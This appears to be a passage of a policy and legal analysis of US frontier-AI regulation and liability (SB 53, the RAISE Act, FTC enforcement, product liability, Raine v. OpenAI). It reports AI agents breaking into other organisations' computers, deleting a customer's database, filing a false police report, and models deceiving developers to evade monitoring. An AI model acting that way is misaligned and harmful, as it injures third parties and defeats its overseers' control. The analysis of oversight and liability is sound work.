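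Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a spending trigger partly because compute thresholds can miss capable models. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. That month OpenAI released o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which rely heavily on computation done while answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly below the bill's threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at writing code.

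Training compute is also getting harder to count. It is unclear whether a developer should include the computation used to produce synthetic training data, the computation from a run that failed and had to restart, or the computation a model uses to keep learning after its release. If two states set different rules, the same model could fall under the law in only one of them. The definition of research spending is also open to dispute, but accountants have decades of practice applying it to tax credits. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would create a worse problem, because a company that never tested for them would never find out that the law applied to it.

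Inspecting a single model would miss some dangers. A spy might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor the models. A company might also own two models that could each pass a safety test alone but be dangerous together, such as a skilled autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan liken AI to finance rather than pharmaceuticals. A pill doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does after shipping it, but a bank's carelessness can quickly make a safe product risky. A model on a company's own servers is like the bank's product, since the company can change it, connect it to new tools or stop monitoring how people use it. An open-weight model is more like the pill, because its developer cannot recall the copies.

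They also think rules on uses are poorly suited to frontier risks. A model may learn during training to deceive people, and the customer who later uses it is unlikely to notice. Such rules can also apply far too broadly. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, might have required a business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

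A spending trigger determines which companies are regulated but leaves their duties open. Ball and Ramakrishnan outline a range of duties without choosing among them. The lightest rules would require companies to regularly disclose any dangerous new abilities they had found in their models and how they had tested for them. Stricter rules could make companies follow a written risk protocol, hire independent auditors or appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspections. The range is so wide that supporters of company-based regulation could disagree about nearly everything a developer should have to do.

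A company might try to stay under $1 billion by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators have long had ways to treat companies under common control as one, and such a split would be easy to notice because there are so few frontier developers.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, is broadly a law of this kind. It combines a compute threshold with duties that cover much of a company's conduct, a mixture that Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested as a possible intermediate step.

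The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by booking its sales through a sister firm.

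A large frontier developer has to:

- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures its model weights, uses outside assessors and manages its own internal use of its models, and then comply with that framework;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days;
- publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
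- send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement is reasonable and made in good faith. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify any redactions and keep the redacted information for five years.

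Under the law, a risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model would also have to contribute by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of incident count:

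1. Somebody steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

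Only the fourth category clearly covers a near miss. A company might never have to report a swarm of agents that attacked other companies' computers but hurt nobody. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators narrowed some of these categories to incidents that result in harm. This seems a mistake, since a near miss can warn regulators before anyone is hurt.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Beginning in January 2027, the public will get a yearly summary that does not identify the companies. The Office of Emergency Services can pass a report to legislators or federal agencies, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a model off the market.

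Employees may know about problems that no report mentions. SB 53 protects those who tell regulators or their employer about violations, or about dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The protection covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and report the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter. An earlier draft protected contractors too, but legislators removed them. The protection would not apply to a METR evaluator embedded at Anthropic, who is not Anthropic's employee.

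A large developer that breaks these rules, including the promises in its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

### New York's RAISE Act and federal pre-emption

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and imposed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

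| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Time to report a safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Who oversees it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
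| Whistleblower protection | For employees who work on safety risks | None in the act |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York chose its Department of Financial Services as the overseer. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff have experience regulating companies continuously, even if they have never examined an AI model.

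As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides either law. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in late 2025, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and the states kept legislating. Three states now have statutes requiring frontier safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The third is presumably Illinois (SB 315).

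Congress could still override all three. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed pre-empting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July, with duties that depend on the developer's size. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Trump could veto any bill they pass.

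### Amodei's plan of November 2026

Anthropic's position on federal law shifted during the year. Quartz (2026) reported that in June the company wanted civil penalties tied to a company's global revenue, and wanted state rules to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

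Under the draft, outside evaluators could have certified themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have owed no deference to the department or the evaluators. The draft would have required the judge to consider how blocking the model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but would not have required the judge to consider the harm of leaving it available. It would also have overridden the laws of California, New York and Illinois, as the FRONTIER Act would. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

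Amodei's essay of 30 November moved back towards the June position. He wanted federal law to be mainly a floor, which states could exceed in most areas, and did not want compliance to shield a company from liability, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, set out what the law would contain:

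1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, check frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government can block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
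3. Embedded evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A speed limit prevents full *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without human involvement. One way to do this is to make companies wait before a much stronger model may help to build the next.
5. The law moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three principles are ordinary company regulation, like that for banks, and the last two are pacing measures. The power to block training connects the two groups, because an agency that stops a training run until the developer improves its safeguards has imposed a pause on that company, even if its rivals carry on. Amodei still rejects a pause for everyone, but for the fifth principle he now prefers blocking certain models to capping the computation companies use for research. The block would apply to models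 that reach set levels of capability without matching safeguards. Parekh thinks the result would be close to a "license to train".

This adds the enforcement that the earlier proposals lacked. A lab could ignore the 2023 letter without penalty, but a company that failed this test could not legally go ahead. The agency would fully meet Bovens's definition of a forum.

OpenAI's plan has no such body. On the same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. As Parekh pointed out, Altman and Brockman gave government no role and proposed no enforcement. Until Congress acts, no outsider can enforce Anthropic's promises either, including Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody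 could build AI safely.

Anthropic has begun to apply its own 14-day waiting period, shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for the law (Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026)). Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each model and then immediately uses it to help build the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. These are upper limits, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

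The wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned about this difficulty of deciding what counts as a new model. A regulator could avoid this problem by comparing the best model a company uses for research today with the best one it used 90 days ago, however many versions came between.

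The power to block releases may matter more as a reform of existing practice than as a new power. According to ARI, the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". This slows companies down without requiring anyone to explain their decisions, and a company cannot learn much from a blocked release if it does not know the reason. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary decisions. Such a process would make the government accountable too.

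### What reaches the people in charge

A company's shareholders bear the cost of a fine, and the executive who made the decision may not be affected. SB 53 doesn't require any named person to sign for a company's safety claims. An early version of SB 1047 required annual certification reports from developers, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior (California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024)). Legislators dropped the perjury provision before passing the bill.

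After Enron, Congress made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. An AI executive could similarly certify that the company ran every test it promised in its framework. Certifying that a model is safe would achieve less, because safety is still a matter of judgement and a prosecutor could rarely prove that the executive knew the claim was false.

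Directors already have a duty to monitor for disasters, at least in Delaware, where Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. The board had allegedly made no effort to set up a system to monitor food safety, the most important risk in its business. For an AI developer, loss of control is an obvious equivalent. The quarterly whistleblower reports that SB 53 requires would make it harder for directors to claim they were not informed.

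But shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, and any damages normally go to the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' returns, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. An outsider whose database a Claude agent deleted could not, and would have to rely on product liability law.

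Going public also exposes Anthropic's leaders to personal liability. If the company's registration statement contains a material falsehood, the directors and the officers who signed it can owe damages to people who bought the shares, unless they investigated properly first. The filing now includes statements about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Investors who lost money on a false safety claim may therefore be the people best placed to make Amodei pay for it personally.

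A chief executive answers first to the board, so it matters who chooses the board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (Fortune, 2026) explains the unusual arrangement described in the 2026 filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the directors. On almost everything else, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote. Public shareholders have almost no control. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the 50.1% vote. They lose it if fewer than three of them are in the holding company for 90 days.

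On paper, this makes the board a better forum than most. Most of its members do not owe their seats to Amodei or to investors who want faster growth, and a board can dismiss a chief executive. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace any director who turns against him. The trust's power over Anthropic's board has no end date but can be amended, so its independence depends on how strict the rules for amending it are. The trust makes the founders answer to trustees, but the public has no part in choosing those trustees.

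A board's legal power may not be enough for it to prevail in a real dispute. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which also answered to no shareholders, dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

### What a million-dollar fine means to these companies

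SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large, and a smaller share for larger companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in $350 billion in 2024, or about $1 million every 90 seconds. Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter of 2026 came to roughly $1 million every 13 minutes.

Legislators had cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis, but Alphabet would have earned even that amount in 15 minutes. New York's $3 million fine for repeat violations is also small for a company of that size. The European Union's AI Act sets a maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, that would be more than $10 billion.

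If skipping a promised test let a company release a model two weeks early and earn an extra $50 million, a $1 million fine would be a reasonable business expense. The attorney general would have to prove 50 violations to cancel the profit. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and demands for internal documents, which a company might fear more than the fine. A revenue-based penalty, as Anthropic proposed in June, would be much harder to ignore.

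### Whether disclosure changes conduct

SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. But the company writes the framework and can rewrite it. Suppose it has promised not to train a model beyond some level until its security improves. It could remove the promise, start training the next day and publish its reasons up to 30 days later, without obviously breaking the law.

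Over two years, each of the three leading developers "walked back or worked around" its own safety commitments, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ARI also complained that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. A company could publish a poor framework, follow it and still comply with SB 53.

Disclosure can still work if somebody reads it and can act on it. The best-known evidence comes from Los Angeles, which made restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows from 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hygiene scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. But Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) attributed the apparent fall in illness to an earlier salmonella outbreak, and found no convincing sign that the grades had helped. A diner can also understand a C in a window more easily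 than a customer can compare two frameworks of a hundred pages each.

Disclosure is more likely to influence a company when experts read it, and METR's public disagreement with Anthropic may already have had some effect. Disclosure would matter more if a regulator had the same access as METR and could also demand changes. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services summaries and incident reports, but the office has to find the expertise to understand them.

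### Developers and deployers below the trigger

A high trigger spares university laboratories and 20-person start-ups from producing an annual framework, which they would struggle to do. But it can also exempt companies with a lot of money. In 2025 Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised billions of dollars and had no product to sell. A company like that cannot be a "large" developer under SB 53, because the law counts revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it as soon as it spent or planned to spend $1 billion in a year.

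If such a company trained a model above 10^26 operations, it would have to publish basic facts about the model and report incidents. But SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the company would face none for failing to comply. A company that stays below 10^26 operations, perhaps by distilling a stronger model, has no duties under the law.

Banking shows what can go wrong just below a size threshold. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for automatically applying the strictest federal rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it failed in 2023. Regulators could have applied more of those rules to it anyway, but chose lighter ones.

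SB 53 places no duties on deployers, such as a hospital that relies on a model for diagnosis, or PocketOS, whose database an agent deleted. Even the model's developer would not have had to report that accident, because it was far too small. Most of the harm AI does to individuals is likely to be too small to report as well.

The gap will grow if dangerous capabilities keep getting cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected this objection and admitted they had no very good answer to it. If only a few dozen companies could build such systems, a second set of company rules with a lower threshold might cover them. If anyone could, governments might have to restrict who may possess powerful models, which would seriously reduce personal liberty. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubted that such restrictions would work without close international cooperation. They had more confidence in spending heavily to protect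 critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models to defend it.

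## Liability and consumer law for AI products

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover a handful of developers and mostly very large harms, but ordinary liability and consumer law applies to companies and harms of any size. A start-up with one product can owe damages to one injured customer. Nobody has to wait for Congress to use this law, which was Khan's main point.

Mark Zuckerberg also thinks existing law is strong, but he treats the threat of enforcement as enough, while Khan wants officials to enforce it. In September 2026 he said that AI companies already face "significant liability" for harm, so each lab has an incentive to train its models at a safe pace without a coordinated slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument about market forces. Whether Khan or Zuckerberg is right depends largely on what someone would have to prove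 to hold an AI company liable.

American law offers three main routes. Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, appears twice in the table because unfairness and deception have different tests.

| Route | Who can bring a case | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The people harmed | The company owed them a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused harm of a kind it could have foreseen |
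| Product liability | The people harmed | The product had a defect, and the defect caused the injury |
| Section 5, unfairness | The FTC | The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh |
| Section 5, deception | The FTC | A claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices |

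### Negligence

In 1947, in a case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a rough formula for reasonable care. A company should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a test costs $1 million and would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million accident. The test is worth $5 million, so under the formula a company that skips it is careless. Juries rarely do this calculation, but it explains why a company that could cause enormous harm has to be more careful than one that could not.

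Nobody has settled what a reasonable AI developer does before releasing a model. A lawyer suing over an AI agent may therefore have only the opinions of experts who disagree, with no equivalent of the building code that a lawyer could cite over a collapsed balcony. SB 53 could help because it makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, and a jury may well think a company careless if it ignored its own framework.

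Companies also dispute what they could have foreseen. A woman sued OpenAI in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence may succeed, because courts are often reluctant to hold a company liable for a stranger's crime. But it gets weaker each time a company learns of a similar case, and it hardly applies to harm done by an AI agent that the company was running itself.

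### Product liability

Under product liability law, a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. If a defect makes a kettle explode, for example, the maker is liable even if it tested the kettle thoroughly. The defect can be a manufacturing error, a dangerous design, or a missing warning. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so cases about AI mostly concern design and warnings.

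In California, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This is a big advantage to someone suing over a model that even its developer doesn't fully understand.

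To bring a product liability claim over an AI system, a plaintiff first has to persuade the court that software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The court ruled against them because product liability covers objects, not the ideas in a book. A chatbot's answers closely resemble the contents of that book. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than its words.

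Product liability mainly covers injuries to people and damage to their property. Someone who has only lost profits usually has to rely on a contract, and business customers often sign contracts that limit what an AI company can owe them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Their son Adam had died that April, aged 16. The *First Amended Complaint* by their lawyers, Edelson PC, sets out the family's allegations, and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

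According to the Raines, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. By early 2025 it was discussing methods of suicide with him. OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

The design claim rests on changes to OpenAI's instructions for its models. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. The Raines allege that in May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced the refusal with an instruction to make users feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The Raines also argue that a safer design was available, because ChatGPT still firmly refused requests for copyrighted material.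 Under California's second test, the availability of a safer design makes it harder for OpenAI to show that the benefits of its design outweighed the risks.

To win the failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiffs must show that the danger was known or knowable when OpenAI released the model, and that a warning would have made a difference. They say a proper warning would have let them monitor or prevent Adam's use of ChatGPT.

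The Raines also allege that OpenAI was facing competition from Google and others when Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o, overruled objections from the safety team and cut months of testing. If a jury accepts this, OpenAI would have to pay partly because it moved faster than its safety team wanted.

*Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*, a law firm's commentary, notes that OpenAI disputes the claims. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, that he had shown signs of being at risk long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If his earlier troubles would have led to his death anyway, the claim fails on causation. Another commentary from the same firm, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use*, treats whether ChatGPT is a product as a question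 central to the case.

The case has moved slowly. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy combined it with 11 other ChatGPT lawsuits and paused them until a new judge could take over, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported combining the cases and the Raines' side opposed it, presumably because theirs was the oldest and could be delayed. The families were still litigating in San Francisco on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026). OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users in February, so any verdict will concern a product the company has already replaced several times.

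### The new European directive and the AI LEAD Act

European Union legislation has settled some of the points the Raines have to argue. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault.

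The directive also deals with the difficulty of finding evidence inside a complex system:

- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court can presume it.
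- A company remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale from updates it controls or from its system's continued learning.

Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health, which matters for chatbot cases. It also includes the loss of personal data, but not of data used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, so a business could not claim under these rules if an AI agent deleted its database. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, and this covers some open-weight models. Companies can normally defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this will be harder for developers that have published warnings about loss of control.

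In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a similar law for the United States, the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general sue developers in federal court. Developers could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. The act would also bar developers from using their terms of service to waive users' rights, and would let states give people stronger protection.

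Both laws make a developer more likely to have to pay for a given accident, but they don't limit how fast it may train its next model.

### What Section 5 can do

Section 5 of the FTC Act has an advantage over private lawsuits because the FTC can act before anyone is hurt, as long as a practice is likely to cause substantial injury. The agency also doesn't have to prove that the company meant any harm.

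Deception is often the easier case to bring. If a company advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers while its own tests suggest otherwise, the FTC can compare the advertisement with the tests. A company that breaks a public promise to hire auditors could also face a deception claim, though companies can protect themselves from such claims by promising less.

The FTC's main weakness is its limited power to make companies pay for a first offence. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's usual way of making companies repay consumers. A first offence now typically leads to an order to stop, which often lasts 20 years, with fines of around $50,000 per violation if the company breaks it. But the FTC can also order a company to delete its models, as it did in 2021 with face-recognition models that the photo app Everalbum had built with customers' pictures.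 A frontier developer that had to delete a model might lose billions of dollars and months of work.

States have their own consumer laws, often with larger penalties. On 14 October 2026, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety (Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*).

Private groups can't sue under Section 5, but California's Unfair Competition Law lets them bring similar claims if they have lost money or property. Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under that law on 12 November. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists attacks and deceptions by the companies' AI agents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police, and quotes company executives' warnings of catastrophe. The groups want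 a court order, not damages. An order to stop training until the companies could control their agents would impose a pause without a new statute. Few trial judges would want to issue one, and the groups would first have to show that the law protects them from harm that has mostly not yet happened.

### Keppel and races to the bottom

Khan's most original suggestion was to use another part of Section 5, the ban on "unfair methods of competition". According to Wright, Khan thinks it could apply to a developer that does something dangerous knowing this may force its rivals to follow. The precedent is *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.* (1934), a case about penny sweets.

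Keppel sold children sweets, a few of which had a penny hidden in the wrapper, so a lucky child got the money back. The sweets were inferior to those sold without a prize, but children preferred the gamble. Other manufacturers thought it wrong to encourage children to gamble, but they lost business unless they copied Keppel. The Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could ban the practice even though it was neither fraudulent nor a threat of monopoly. The Court objected to competition that penalises rivals who feel "a powerful moral compulsion" not to join in.

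The heads of AI companies say they would like to slow down but can't while others race. The FTC could use those statements as evidence.

The comparison has weaknesses. The Court could rely on a widely shared view that luring children into gambling is wrong, whereas President Trump and many voters think that building AI quickly is good. The FTC would also have to name a specific practice. "Training too fast" is too vague, but releasing models before finishing the tests a company has promised might be specific enough. In the 1980s, appeals courts also became less willing to let the agency condemn conduct that ordinary antitrust law allows. In *E.I. du Pont de Nemours v. FTC* (1984), the court required evidence of an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. An AI company could usually offer some business reason for releasing a better product early.

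Still, an FTC order under *Keppel* that banned the same dangerous shortcut for every developer would let a company give it up without losing customers to its rivals, which a damages claim can't do. The companies wouldn't need to agree among themselves, so the ban wouldn't raise cartel concerns.

### When executives are personally liable

In a private lawsuit, a chief executive is liable for a company's wrongful act only if he or she took part in it, ordered it or approved it. The Raines' lawyers therefore wrote at length about Altman's alleged part in the launch of GPT-4o. The Raines also sued up to ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors who, they say, helped push the model out early. To succeed against any of these people, they will need evidence of who decided what, such as emails or testimony.

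The FTC can bring a case against an individual who took part in an unlawful practice or had the authority to control it. In 2023, when Khan was chair, it did so against James Cory Rellas, the chief executive of the alcohol delivery company Drizly, after a data breach. The order applies to Rellas as well as Drizly, and if he later runs another company that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must set up a security programme there.

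Criminal liability can go further, but only where a statute provides for it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 because rats had got into a food warehouse. He had told subordinates to deal with the rats, but American food law punishes executives who had the power to prevent a violation and failed to. No federal statute imposes that kind of duty on the head of an AI company.

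Khan was therefore right that enforcers can already bring cases, at least civil ones, against chief executives. It is less certain that the executives would bear the penalties themselves. Companies usually insure their senior staff and cover their legal costs, and can often pay damages on behalf of executives who acted in good faith. An executive would find it harder to pass on an order like Drizly's to someone else.

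### From Rytr to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC's own policy changed substantially within a year. In 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, the FTC barred Rytr from selling its review-writing tool. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chair, it set that order aside. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the FTC concluded that the original case did not meet the requirements of Section 5 and that the order unduly burdened innovation.

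On 30 September 2026 a senior FTC official said the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls this the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. The FTC also planned to question METR, which the companies had used to investigate some of the incidents.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation began earlier in the year. The official said that Ferguson was already worried before the attack on Hugging Face in July and that the attack made the matter more urgent. Amodei's essay of 12 September is therefore unlikely to have prompted the investigation, though it could have affected how hard the agency pursued it.

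On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Curi reported that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later, presumably including METR. The FTC has limited power to punish nonprofits, but it can ask them for evidence.

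An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas the next day but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). This was the latest official statement on the investigation. A demand for documents is not an accusation, and such investigations can take years or end quietly. But Anthropic and OpenAI now have to answer questions from a body that can take them to court, which the White House accord doesn't require.

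Ferguson can argue that he has been consistent. Rytr supplied a tool that customers might misuse, and he thought the FTC had not shown that the tool hurt anyone. In 2026 the companies were running the agents themselves, and the agents broke into other people's computers. The distinction is reasonable, but it implies that the FTC should mostly act after the damage is done. The statute doesn't require the FTC to wait, and waiting would be a bad policy for the worst dangers of AI.

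### The intent problem

Hacking into another company's computers is a crime in the United States under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says that what OpenAI's agents did would have been a felony if a person had done it. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) agreed that a person who knowingly broke in this way would be committing a crime, but thought the question was more complex when an AI agent does it.

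Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained to a Senate subcommittee in late September 2026 why the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may not cover hacking by AI agents. The act applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission, Zweifel-Keegan reported. An AI agent is not a person in law, so its aims don't count. If nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to attack Hugging Face, perhaps nobody had the intent that the crime requires. The victim's right to sue under the act depends on the same violation. Ohm attributed the problem to Congress having written the hacking laws without agents in mind. He did not think that agents act independently of the companies that make them.

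Anthropic was in the same position as OpenAI. Around the end of July, it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

If a developer was surprised by the first break-in but repeats the test unchanged, almost certain that its agents will attack somebody again, it may be found to have intended the attack, because criminal law often treats knowing that a result is practically certain as intending it. But if the developer knew only that there was some risk, it was at most reckless, and recklessness about the access itself isn't enough under this act.

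Negligence law requires no intent, so a company hacked by an AI agent can sue the agent's developer for careless containment. But it may struggle to recover purely financial losses, because courts often reject such claims between companies that have no contract with each other. Congress could fill the gap by making it an offence to recklessly run an agent that breaks into someone's computer. The law would need careful wording, or it might deter researchers from testing agents for dangerous behaviour.

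### How liability changes the race

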